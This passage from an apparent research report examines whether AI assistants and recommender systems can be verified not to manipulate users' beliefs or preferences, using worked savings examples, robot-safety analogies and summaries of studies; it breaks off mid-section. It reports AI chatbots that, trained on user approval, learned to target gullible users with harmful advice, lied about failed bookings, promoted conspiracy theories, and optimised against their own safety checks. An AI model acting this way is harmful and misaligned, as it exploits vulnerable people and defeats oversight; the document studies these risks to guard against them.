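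Real arguments are also hard for the models to judge. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight language models, including GPT-5.5, judged which reply had succeeded in each of 3,016 pairs. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this error is probably unavoidable, because two people can react differently to the same argument. But the models also systematically gave too little weight to emotional appeals, a mistake that matters for manipulation. They agreed with one another much more than with people, so a developer who checks one simulated person against several others may only be confirming a shared error.

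The study by Shen and colleagues comes closest to the saver's situation. Chatbots gave everyday advice to 1,035 people, sometimes while pursuing a hidden aim such as selling something or making the person dependent on the chatbot. Four language models then read each conversation and predicted the person's final belief. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in belief ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the conversations contained useful information.

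The errors were still large. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had a typical error of 20 points out of 100 (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight). Predicting the average change for everybody would give an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. Information about the person's personality and background noticeably improved the predictions of only one of the four models. Compared with GPT-4o's 20-point error, the saver's limit leaves a margin of 10 points after two messages and about 1 point after three.

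Training on past experiments makes models more accurate. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model came 36% closer to the real distribution of answers in studies it had never seen. The improvement was 71% for new conditions within a study when the model had trained on that study's other conditions. A developer would therefore probably gain most from data on its own assistant and users. This training reduces the error but doesn't establish an upper bound on it.

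### The assistant can find the model's mistakes

Suppose a company trains an assistant to sell fund A, and a model of the saver rejects every message that it predicts will push the saver's belief above 0.9. Strong messages that the model wrongly rates as weak still get through, and they sell the fund. Training therefore favours the messages that the model gets wrong, even if nobody intends this.

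The more messages a system searches through, the more likely it is to find one that the model gets badly wrong. If the model badly underestimates one message in 100, then 200 messages chosen independently at random have an 87% chance of including at least one of these errors.

Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. A language model playing the listener changed its view more, on average, in response to the naive persuader. In one case its view moved by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the repeated sentence and by less than 0.01 for GPT-5's arguments. An assistant trained on this listener would learn to repeat itself, and a verifier that relied on the listener might approve arguments that move people but not the model.

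Shen and colleagues found some evidence that the problem is smaller. Three of their four models predicted belief change about equally well whether or not the chatbot was manipulating the person. But their chatbots followed fixed instructions and were not trained against the predictor, so the experiment did not include a search for the predictor's errors. A better test would train an assistant against a simulated user and then measure its effect on volunteers. Moore and colleagues suggest a similar experiment as future work.

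### Choices do not reveal beliefs

Researchers cannot observe beliefs and preferences directly, so they infer them. Models that predict exactly the same choices can therefore imply different things about what happened in a person's mind.

Suppose the saver's belief starts at 0.5, and the saver buys fund A once that belief reaches a threshold. In one model, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.85. In another, c is 1.5 and the threshold is about 0.93. After two messages the belief is 0.8 in the first model and 0.889 in the second, so the saver doesn't buy in either. After three messages it is 0.889 and 0.958, and the saver buys in both. The two models predict the same purchases, but after three messages the belief exceeds the limit of 0.9 only in the second.

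More purchase data would not help. If t is the threshold expressed as the natural logarithm of the odds, the saver buys when

c × n × ln L ≥ t

Multiplying both c and t by 1.5 changes nothing, so the data determine only the ratio of t to c. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly noted that even unlimited data often cannot determine what a person wants.

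Moore and colleagues found a version of this problem in practice. They built three simulated listeners. The first represents a claim, such as "social media are making people stupid", and a few related beliefs as a small network. A language model splits each message into separate points and estimates how each point bears on these beliefs, and a fixed rule then updates the network. The second listener is a language model with a description of the network in its prompt, and the third is a plain language model. The researchers compared the listeners' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions. They then had each listener rank the naive persuader alongside five leading AI models.

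| Simulated listener | Average error against real people | Rank of the naive persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief network with a fixed update rule | 0.1429 | 6th of 6 |
| Language model told about the network | 0.1450 | 1st of 6 |
| Plain language model | 0.1454 | 2nd of 6 |

The errors are almost equal and were measured on only one claim and 76 people, so they don't show which listener is best. But the three listeners' predictions differ completely on whether repeating a sentence is the best or the worst way to persuade someone. Common sense favours the network, though it would help less in choosing between two subtle forms of flattery.

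Researchers can ask people what they believe, which would distinguish the two savers above. But reporting a belief is also behaviour, and people may use the response scale carelessly. Moore and colleagues add that asking repeatedly can change how people behave. Preferences are harder to measure this way, because people may not know what they would want after a change they have not experienced.

### Deployment changes the people

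A model learned from last year's users may not accurately describe people who use AI later. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn, and their odds of being persuaded by an AI were then 42% lower than a control group's. If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. The statistical evidence is only moderate (p = 0.045), but it suggests that even a short exercise can change how people respond to AI persuasion.

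In this case an old model would be too cautious, which is the safer mistake. Experience can also make people easier to influence, for instance if months of good recipe advice lead them to trust an assistant's advice about money. In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, people's opinion of an AI carried over from one task to the next. Using the assistant may therefore make people more or less responsive than they were when the developer measured them before launch.

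This obstacle seems easier to manage than the other two. A developer can repeat the measurements, update the model and let old certificates expire. This works only if people change little between measurements, and it does not protect the users whose reactions reveal that the model is out of date.

### Black boxes with a few readable parts

Nearly all these tools are black-box simulators, level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The missing mechanism matters more for a proof that somebody has to audit than for science that needs only good predictions.

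The belief network of Moore and colleagues looks more like an audited causal model, since a reader can inspect its beliefs and update rule. But a language model still decides how strongly each message bears on each belief, and no one has established a bound on its errors. The researchers built networks for 27 debating topics, averaging 3.45 beliefs each, and acknowledge that building one for every topic may be impractical.

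Binz and colleagues took a step towards level 2, where a machine proposes causal models that people can test. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 suggested a rule for how people choose between two products with expert ratings. They used Centaur to find choices the rule predicted wrongly, then revised the rule. The final version fitted the data about as well as Centaur did and was simple enough to read. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and each product had only four ratings. A conversation offers far more ways to influence someone, so a comparable model of persuasion is far off.

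### The same model could plan manipulation

A model that is good enough to certify an assistant is also good enough to help a manipulator. A verifier uses the model to predict how far a message would move a particular person, and a manipulator could test a thousand messages on it and send the one with the largest predicted effect. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that better simulated listeners could be used this way. Developers already train persuasive chatbots on simulated people, though for good causes. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a system that uses simulated users to improve chatbots that give emotional support or persuade people to donate to charity.

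A manipulator can also succeed with a much less accurate model. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 is far too low for a guarantee. But if GPT-4o predicted the relative effects of messages with the same correlation, it would pick the stronger of two about 65% of the time (assuming that predicted and actual effects follow a joint bell curve). Learned models are therefore likely to become useful for manipulation well before they are useful for certification.

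The usual reply is that access can be restricted. A regulator or independent auditor could keep the model, test each assistant and tell the company only whether it passed. This would keep detailed predictions from most outsiders, but a company could still learn which messages barely pass by submitting enough versions, so the auditor would also have to limit submissions. Secrecy also makes it harder for independent experts to check the model, although they could do so under confidentiality agreements.

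Restricting access to models of people may hinder manipulators less than it seems to. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that language models can persuade people without planning around what the listener knows and wants. The case for restriction is strongest for models that predict the reactions of named individuals. A model that gives only an upper limit, such as "c is never more than 1.5", is much less dangerous to publish, because it rules out some reactions without revealing which words would produce the others.

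## Can a guarantee cover every user, including the most easily influenced?

No learned model can yet reliably predict how much a message will influence a particular person. A developer can instead use a worst-case human model, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommended in 2024 under the name of nondeterminism. The developer then doesn't forecast how any one user will respond, and the assistant must obey the rule against manipulation for everyone in a set of possible people. Engineers already verify cars and robots this way, because there is a limit to how fast a human body can move. Nobody has found a similar limit on how fast a mind can change, so a guarantee that covered every user would leave an assistant that gives advice almost nothing it could safely say.

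### The price of covering one more kind of saver

In the savings example, the assistant could send three messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Allowing for savers with a responsiveness, c, of up to 1.5 reduces the number to two. Extending the range down to 0.5 doesn't change the number further, because less responsive savers stay further below the limit of 0.9.

If the users also include a saver with c = 4, one message would multiply that saver's odds by 16 and raise their belief to 0.94, so the assistant cannot send any messages.

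| Savers the guarantee covers | Messages allowed | Where a Bayesian saver ends up |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 only | 3 | 0.889 |
| c from 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 | 0.800 |
| c from 0.5 to 4 | 0 | 0.500 |

The assistant could send weaker messages instead. The saver's final odds are the combined likelihood ratio of all the messages raised to the power c, so the combined ratio can be at most 9^(1/c). For c = 4 this is about 1.73, which would bring a Bayesian saver to a probability of 0.634. The assistant would have to stop there even if the evidence for fund A were overwhelming. As the largest c in the set grows, the permitted ratio approaches 1, which is no evidence.

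The whole guarantee therefore depends on the largest c that the developer includes, and on whether anyone can justify stopping there.

### How engineers verify machines that move among people

A reachable set contains every position that someone could occupy at a given moment. If a pedestrian cannot move faster than 2 metres per second, then three seconds from now they will be within 6 metres of where they are now. A car whose path stays out of that circle for those three seconds cannot hit them, whatever they intend to do, so the proof does not need a model of their psychology.

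Circles like this grow quickly, and a cautious car may never get past them. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a zebra crossing where conventional methods so overestimate the set of movements a pedestrian could make that neither of two approaching automated cars can proceed. The paper uses recorded walks, sorted by type of behaviour, to make the set smaller. The smaller set is more useful, but a pedestrian who does something absent from the recordings could move outside it.

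Frequent updating also helps. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) allows 10 to 100 milliseconds to compute a reachable set before the car's next control decision. The pedestrian in the example moves at most 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so the car's information is never far out of date.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used probabilities to let a small flying robot get closer to a walking person when it could predict them well. The robot assumes that the person is heading for a known goal by the most direct route. It gives each possible step a probability proportional to

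e^(β × Q)

where Q measures how good the step is for reaching the goal. If β (beta) is large, the robot expects the best step almost every time, and if β is 0, it expects all steps equally. Economists and psychologists often read β as how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues read it as how far the robot should trust its own model, and the robot re-estimates it after every step. When a person walks around a coffee spill that the robot does not know about, β falls, the predictions spread out and the robot gives the person more room. The planner rejects any path with a predicted collision probability above 1%.

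Simulated tests of the method used 48 recorded walks by 16 people. In the coffee-spill walks, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther from the person and reached its goal sooner than robots with β fixed at a high or a low value. When people walked to a goal that was not in the robot's model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

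The 1% is not a firm guarantee, because the planner saves time by using the highest collision probability at any single moment in place of the probability for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to make up for it. They also assume that the person does not react to the robot. That is reasonable for a small drone that keeps out of the way, but manipulation works through people's reactions.

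Later work has made the sets more rigorous and the filters less cautious. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) treats predicting human motion as a reachability problem. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) certifies learned safety filters that account for a robot's uncertain beliefs as well as physical positions. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that converts errors on past cases into a bound for new ones, and finds that the filter can be much more permissive if verification concentrates on situations where the robot's inferences are likely to be reliable. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the approach to a language model that makes driving decisions. Its verification step computes every position that surrounding traffic might occupy, removes decisions that could lead to a collision, and keeps a fail-safe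 manoeuvre available at all times.

#### Safe from blame

Cars on a busy road cannot avoid every position another car could reach. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a mathematical model called responsibility-sensitive safety as a standard that every self-driving car should meet.

As a simplified example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The front car can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 25 metres to stop. The rear car takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it covers 20 metres before braking and 50 while braking. A gap of 45 metres therefore rules out a collision, however suddenly the front driver brakes.

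*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) explains that the model guarantees that a car following the policy will not be responsible for an accident. Accidents can still happen because other people may drive recklessly. A stronger result is possible when every car in the model behaves as specified. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that the model then rules out collisions along the direction of travel, and derives monitors that check whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes.

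A blame-based guarantee might require an assistant never to lie, flatter or hide evidence, while leaving the user responsible for whatever they then believe. A developer could prove that the assistant meets this requirement without predicting anybody's reaction. But it would be an output-level rule, and the saver with c = 4 could still end up far over the limit.

#### Pilots and drivers who share control

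Other engineers model people who operate machines, which brings them closer to psychology. Wang and Pinto (2023) reviewed this work for aviation in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, and they consider people considerably harder to model than the machine or its physical surroundings. Simple movements follow well-tested laws, such as Fitts' law, which uses a target's distance and width to predict how long someone takes to point at it. But states such as trust, boredom and mental workload are hard to define precisely or measure directly. Even workload, which researchers have studied extensively, has no generally accepted formal definition. A user's susceptibility to persuasion is much more like trust than like pointing.

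In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learn a crude driver model, with a small number of states, from simulated behaviour. They then treat the driver and the automation as players in a game and compute whether any controller can keep the car safe against every move the driver model permits. If none can, the engineer refines the driver model or changes what the automation may do. The savings example works the same way: if c can be 4, no advice passes, and the developer must either justify a smaller set or change the assistant.

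### What beliefs lack

Unlike a person's body, a belief has no known top speed and can't be seen by a camera, and an AI system that detects trouble has no equivalent to stopping a car.

Beliefs can change at any speed, and it would be a mistake to impose a limit. If a saver learns that regulators have closed fund A for fraud, their confidence in it should collapse at once, and a rule against fast changes would block that message. A cap on c is better, because it limits over-reaction and leaves room for strong evidence. But psychology has not established such a cap, and in the face-judging experiment by Kovach and colleagues, no single c fitted people's reactions even to the same recommendation. And while a car cannot raise the top speed of a pedestrian, the assistant can change c, for instance by earning the user's trust.

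Nor can a monitor see a belief. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, encountered this difficulty when they extended the methods of robotics to chatbots. Their safety filter has three parts:

- A fallback policy, which only tries to avoid harm and ignores the task.
- A monitor, which checks before each message whether the fallback could still keep the person safe afterwards, for every human response in an allowed set.
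- An intervention scheme, which lets the message through if it passes the check and otherwise replaces it.

In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child might put a metal bowl in the microwave a minute later. The filter predicts this risk and has the chatbot tell the child to take a microwave-safe bowl instead.

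Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the conversation starts in a state the monitor considers safe, and the person's responses stay within the allowed set, the system never enters a failure state. They define failure by the AI's representation of the situation, because the AI has no direct access to the person's mind. They acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of an offensive remark. The theorem could therefore hold even for an assistant that estimates the saver's belief at 0.8 when it is 0.94.

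The allowed set is the other weak point. Bajcsy and Fisac report that engineers without good human models have usually chosen rigidly pessimistic sets, which make machines overcautious even in ordinary encounters. They hope generative AI will supply tighter sets that are still safe. Evidence on simulated people so far gives little support for this, at least for persuasion.

Silence leaves a false belief in place, so the fallback has to do more than stop. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first experiment, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points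 below where it had started. A correction can undo this kind of harm, at least when it follows immediately. But the researchers knew who had been misled and about what, whereas a monitor in a real product would have to find out. The monitor would also have no false claims to rebut if the assistant had used only flattery or selected facts.

#### A worst-case model of a growing attachment

In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) build a planner of this kind for emotional dependence on a chatbot. They divide the relationship into five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool (stage 0) to letting it displace human relationships (stage 4). The planner infers the stage from cues in the user's messages. Before each reply, it looks for a sequence of future replies that keeps the probability of reaching stage 4 within eight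 turns below a tolerance, such as 5%. The sequence must meet this tolerance under three models of the user, with parameters up to 25% away from the standard values for that type of user. If things go badly, the planner can fall back on encouraging the user to turn to other people.

They ran 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each, divided equally among users of low, medium and high susceptibility. They assigned each type of reply a usefulness score, from 1 for reinforcing companionship to 0.25 for directing the user to other people.

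| How the chatbot chooses replies | Users who reached stage 4 | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most useful reply | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Imitation of current chatbots | 67.7% | 0.76 |
| Planner looking two replies ahead, 5% tolerance | 2.7% | 0.67 |
| Always the safest plan | 0% | about 0.25 |

In the simulation, the planner prevented most of the harm and was only slightly less useful than the imitation of current chatbots. Planning further ahead helped most when the fallback was weak. With the same tolerance and seven replies of planning, 0.2% of users reached stage 4, compared with 9% for a filter that was about as useful and tracked the user's stage but didn't plan ahead.

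The figures depend on invented dynamics. Picano and Niyato took some parameters from studies of real conversations, but they found no published figure for how often a neutral reply leads to escalation, so they set the probability at 6%. Even in a simulation built on its assumptions, the planner's best guess about the user's stage was wrong in 44% of turns. The guarantee also covers only three models for each type of user, and it assumes the system has the type right. If the system classed a highly susceptible user as having low susceptibility, the guarantee would not cover that user, because the two types differ by a factor of two.

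### Average, quantile and worst case

A developer who cannot cover everybody could promise something about most people. An average guarantee limits users' mean belief. A quantile guarantee keeps a stated share of users, such as 95% or 99%, within the limit. A worst-case guarantee keeps every user in the set within it.

In an invented population of savers, 95% have c = 1, 4% have c = 1.5 and 1% have c = 4. Everyone starts at 0.5 and receives the same messages.

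| Messages | Belief, c = 1 | Belief, c = 1.5 | Belief, c = 4 | Mean belief | Savers above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.941 | 0.672 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.996 | 0.806 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.958 | 0.9998 | 0.893 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.99998 | 0.944 | 100% |

After three messages the mean is 0.893, so the assistant meets the average rule, although 5% of savers, or 50,000 in a million, have passed the limit. A 95% quantile rule also permits three messages, but only just. A 99% rule permits two, and a worst-case rule permits none.

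The average is a particularly bad way to detect extreme cases because a belief cannot go above 1. Even if the 1% of savers with c = 4 became completely certain, the mean would be only about 0.001 higher than if they had c = 1.

Quantile rules are a common compromise in engineering, but to use one here, the developer must know what share of users are extreme, and small studies can miss those users. If 1% of people have c = 4, a study of 100 randomly chosen volunteers has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a study of 300 has a 5% chance.

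The other drawback is unfairness, because in this population the harm falls on the same people every time, even when they use another company's assistant. If every user ran a 1% risk in each conversation, it would fall on different people each time. A developer could require the quantile to hold separately within each vulnerable group, which fits the special protection for such groups in Article 5 of the AI Act. But the developer would first have to know who belongs to which group.

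### Who is easily influenced?

A responsiveness of 4 is an invented figure, but people do differ by about that much. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the people whom the AI pushed towards a conspiracy theory moved by 13.6 points on average, and 7% of them moved by at least 40. For someone who starts at 55, the average shift multiplies the odds by about 1.8, and a 40-point shift multiplies them by about 15.5. On the logarithmic scale that c uses, the larger shift is nearly five times the smaller one. Some of the difference must come from careless ratings and from differences between the conversations. Still, a set that ends at c = 1.5 would probably leave out a noticeable number of real people.

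Identifying the most easily influenced users in advance is much harder. In three of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants filled in a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average was only 3.9 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer. Most of this difference came from one component, enjoyment of effortful thinking, which made people harder to persuade.

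People's initial views on the particular question mattered more. Among participants whose initial answer was right, the estimated chance of being talked out of it was 82% for those 50% confident and 60% for those 90% confident. The same person may therefore be hard to influence about physics but easy to influence about pensions, and a verifier that assigns each person one fixed c will miss this.

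Studies of personalised persuasion, reviewed in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), have also produced mixed results. One analysis of three experiments on political persuasion ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy, but the advantage did not hold up in a fourth experiment that had a control group without personalised answers. Another study found that a personalised GPT-4 persuaded people better than human opponents did. The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants and 19 language models. Further training for persuasion raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51% and better prompts by up to 27%, and both mattered more than personalisation. So knowing facts about a person has added little to an AI's persuasive power on average, at least in politics. This is reassuring about targeted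 propaganda, but it also suggests that such facts will not help a verifier much to predict who is at risk.

#### Loneliness and mental illness

Clinical research gives better reasons to expect a group with a high c. According to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), people with psychosis tend to form overconfident beliefs from little evidence, possibly because they give new information too much weight compared with what they already believed, which corresponds to a large c in the savings formula. According to the paper, people with psychiatric diagnoses are also more often isolated and lonely, which makes frequent or long conversations with chatbots more likely. The formula multiplies c by the number of messages, n, so a group with high values of both is at much greater risk than you would expect from either value alone. If each message has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, a saver with c =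 1 who reads three messages reaches 0.63, while a saver with c = 1.5 who reads ten reaches 0.94.

Age may matter in the same way, through exposure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites surveys in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship, while 16% of adults said they had used it for that purpose. These figures measure use and do not show that teenagers react more strongly to each message.

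Chatbots may also behave worse towards vulnerable people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis. Chatbots showed significantly more concerning behaviour towards them than towards simulated healthy adults with the same kinds of request. If this holds for real users, vulnerable people receive more dangerous messages as well as having more dangerous reactions, and a test on healthy volunteers would underestimate both.

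The evidence on whether more vulnerable users are more affected is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) sorted chatbot users into more and less vulnerable groups by mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. Over three weeks, the more vulnerable group did not report greater effects on their social lives (p = 0.40). The result relies on self-reports, and a group average could hide severe effects on a few people. Still, it suggests that a checklist of obvious risk factors is a poor guide to who will be affected.

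Reports from people who have been harmed give some evidence about the most easily influenced users. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found that loneliness was a common factor in users' accounts of becoming dependent on a chatbot companion. The chat-log study covers 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to precede much longer conversations. The same study cites a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

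A quantile guarantee requires knowing what share of all users react like this. Collections of cases can't provide that share, because nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm. Company usage data don't provide it either. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship, but that figure doesn't measure what happens to the people who have them.

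### Training that finds the gullible users

The population table assumed that every saver receives the same messages, but a system that adapts to its users may send the strongest messages to the people who react most.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how this can happen without anyone intending it. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

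Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the researchers made the minority smaller. It also persisted when the descriptions did not call these users gullible, so the chatbot could recognise them from other cues. Several larger models from another family also learned bad behaviour in the settings where all users rewarded it.

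Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Reading conversations could also miss it, because a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including no gullible users. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Screening the training conversations with another language model reduced some harmful behaviour, but in a flight-booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking.

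Language models played all the users, and the written descriptions probably gave clearer signals than real people do, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often this happens in deployed products. But it shows that rewarding user approval is enough to produce targeting, and that a guarantee about the average user would not rule it out.

### Protecting vulnerable users without exploiting them

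A single strict rule for everyone protects the saver with c = 4 but denies useful advice to the other 99%. A rule that adapts to each person would withhold less useful advice, but someone would have to identify who is vulnerable.

The assistant could try to measure c the way Fisac's robot measures β, by watching how the person responds. An ordinary message is too strong, because it puts a saver with c = 4 over the limit before the assistant has learned anything. A message with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is safe, moving the belief of a saver with c = 1 to 0.52 and that of a saver with c = 4 to 0.59. But this 7-point gap is small compared with the noise in people's reports of their own beliefs, and the user would have to keep answering questions about those beliefs.

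Screening with a questionnaire or the person's chat history would produce many errors. Of 10,000 savers, 100 have c = 4. A test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would be far more accurate than the susceptibility questionnaire. It would still flag 990 people who don't have c = 4 along with the 90 who do, so only about 8% of the flagged people would need protection, and 10 vulnerable people would remain unprotected.

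The 990 would get worse advice for no reason. The 90 might object too, since an adult who is easily persuaded still has a right to accurate information about their own savings. But some of the 90 would lose money, or worse, if the assistant treated them like everybody else. The objection is strongest when the assistant protects people by withholding facts. It is much weaker when the assistant presents the opposing evidence as well, slows down or suggests talking to a friend, and it hardly applies if users set stricter limits for themselves in advance. It does not apply to banning flattery and false deadlines for all users, which requires no screening and withholds no useful information.

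A list of vulnerable users, like an accurate human model, would also help a manipulator, and good intentions are a weak safeguard. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained with 10% gullible users almost always justified its harmful advice in its written reasoning as being for the user's own good.

A company could keep the susceptibility estimates in a separate filter that can block messages but never passes the estimates to the assistant. This would stop the sales department or the assistant from looking up the easiest targets. It would not be enough if the company still trained the assistant to win approval or sales, because the assistant could learn whom to target from the conversation itself, as the chatbots in the experiment did. Those chatbots also adapted when their training data was screened. The reward therefore needs at least as much attention as the list of vulnerable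 users, and a company can change the reward without identifying anyone.

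## Can a recommender's effect on preferences be predicted and limited before launch?

A company can include a penalty for changing people's preferences in the reward it uses to train an AI system. The most detailed proposal for this is for recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products each user sees. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argued that a company should forecast how a new recommender will change its users' preferences, and train it to avoid changes that nobody has judged safe. The method worked well in the published tests, which used only simulated users, but its forecasts were least accurate for the recommender that changed users most.

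### Why engagement over time rewards changing people

A recommender shows a user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. Traditional recommenders are designed to satisfy what the user wants now. Companies including YouTube and Meta have also trained recommenders to maximise engagement over many future steps, and a recommender trained this way scores higher if the user becomes easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones.

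It also helps if the user becomes more predictable. In the simulation, the probability that a user picks an item is proportional to

e^(β × v)

where v is the item's value to the user and β is how consistently the user chooses by value. Fisac's robot used a formula of the same kind to predict where a person would walk. Suppose a slate contains one item worth 1 to the user and one worth 0. A user with β = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time, so average engagement is 0.73 or 0.98 per slate. If turning the first kind of user into the second costs the recommender 1 unit of engagement, it recovers the cost in four slates. As with Bob, this pays only for a recommender that plans far enough ahead.

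### Forecasting preferences from past choices

The method needs records of the slates that users saw and the items they picked. It has four steps:

1. The company assumes a choice model, a formula such as the one above that gives the probability of each choice for a person with given preferences.
2. It trains a neural network to read a user's history and estimate the user's current preferences. Nobody can observe preferences, so the company checks the network against the user's next choice. The choice model converts the estimated preferences into a predicted choice, and training brings the predictions closer to what users really picked.
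3. It simulates the new recommender. The recommender produces a slate, the network predicts a choice, and both become part of the history for the next step. Many such runs give a forecast of how preferences would develop.
4. It compares the forecast with a reference path and penalises the recommender for the difference.

Existing users' preferences may already have changed under the old recommender, so a second network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Earlier simulations used hand-written rules for how preferences change, whereas Carroll and colleagues learn these rules from data and assume only the choice model.

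### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues list the kinds of preference change they trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat anything far from these as suspect, instead of defining a bad change. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would have happened under a recommender that picks items at random. The random recommender is a proxy for an unobservable ideal, in which the user could take in all the available content and choose freely from it.

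To measure the distance from a safe path, they take each item the user picked and compare its value to two versions of the user:

distance = sum over all steps of (value to the present self − value to the safe self)

The training objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. If both multiples are one third, the objective is the average of an item's value to the user's present self, their initial self and the self they would have been with the random recommender. The experiment used this equal weighting.

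In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste. Suppose a user's taste starts at 130° and would have drifted to 80° under the random recommender. One recommender pushes it to 270° and shows items there, while another leaves it at 130° and shows items there.

| Value of the item to | User pushed to 270° | User left at 130° |
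|---|---|---|
| The present self | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The initial self | −0.77 | 1.00 |
| The self under a random recommender | −0.98 | 0.64 |
| Sum | −0.75 | 2.64 |

Engagement is the same in both cases, but the sum is much lower for the user who was pushed.

This distance is seriously flawed for verification because it depends on which items the recommender shows, so it can be zero even when the user's taste has changed a great deal. Suppose a user's taste moves from 130° to 270°. An item at 200° is worth 0.34 to the user both before and after, so if the recommender shows that item, the measured distance is zero although the user's taste has turned by 140°. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs, and a guarantee would need one that bounds the change in taste itself. It would also need a fixed limit, because a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh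 the penalty for any shift.

### What the penalty did in simulation

The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and trained the networks on 7,500 of them. Their simulated users followed rules adapted from a theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, users lean towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, though their current tastes carry nine times as much weight. They also expect future feeds to exaggerate the present one, so if one type of item is twice as common as another today, they expect it to be eight times as common later.

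The simulation included two tastes, at 80° and 270°, that made users choose more consistently, with a stronger effect at 270°. The researchers built it this way to give a long-horizon recommender an incentive to change users' preferences, which they acknowledge not every real setting provides. Under the random recommender, most users drifted towards one of these tastes. Some recommenders drove them to the other, and the long-horizon recommender concentrated them in a single region far from where they had started.

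The table gives the results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

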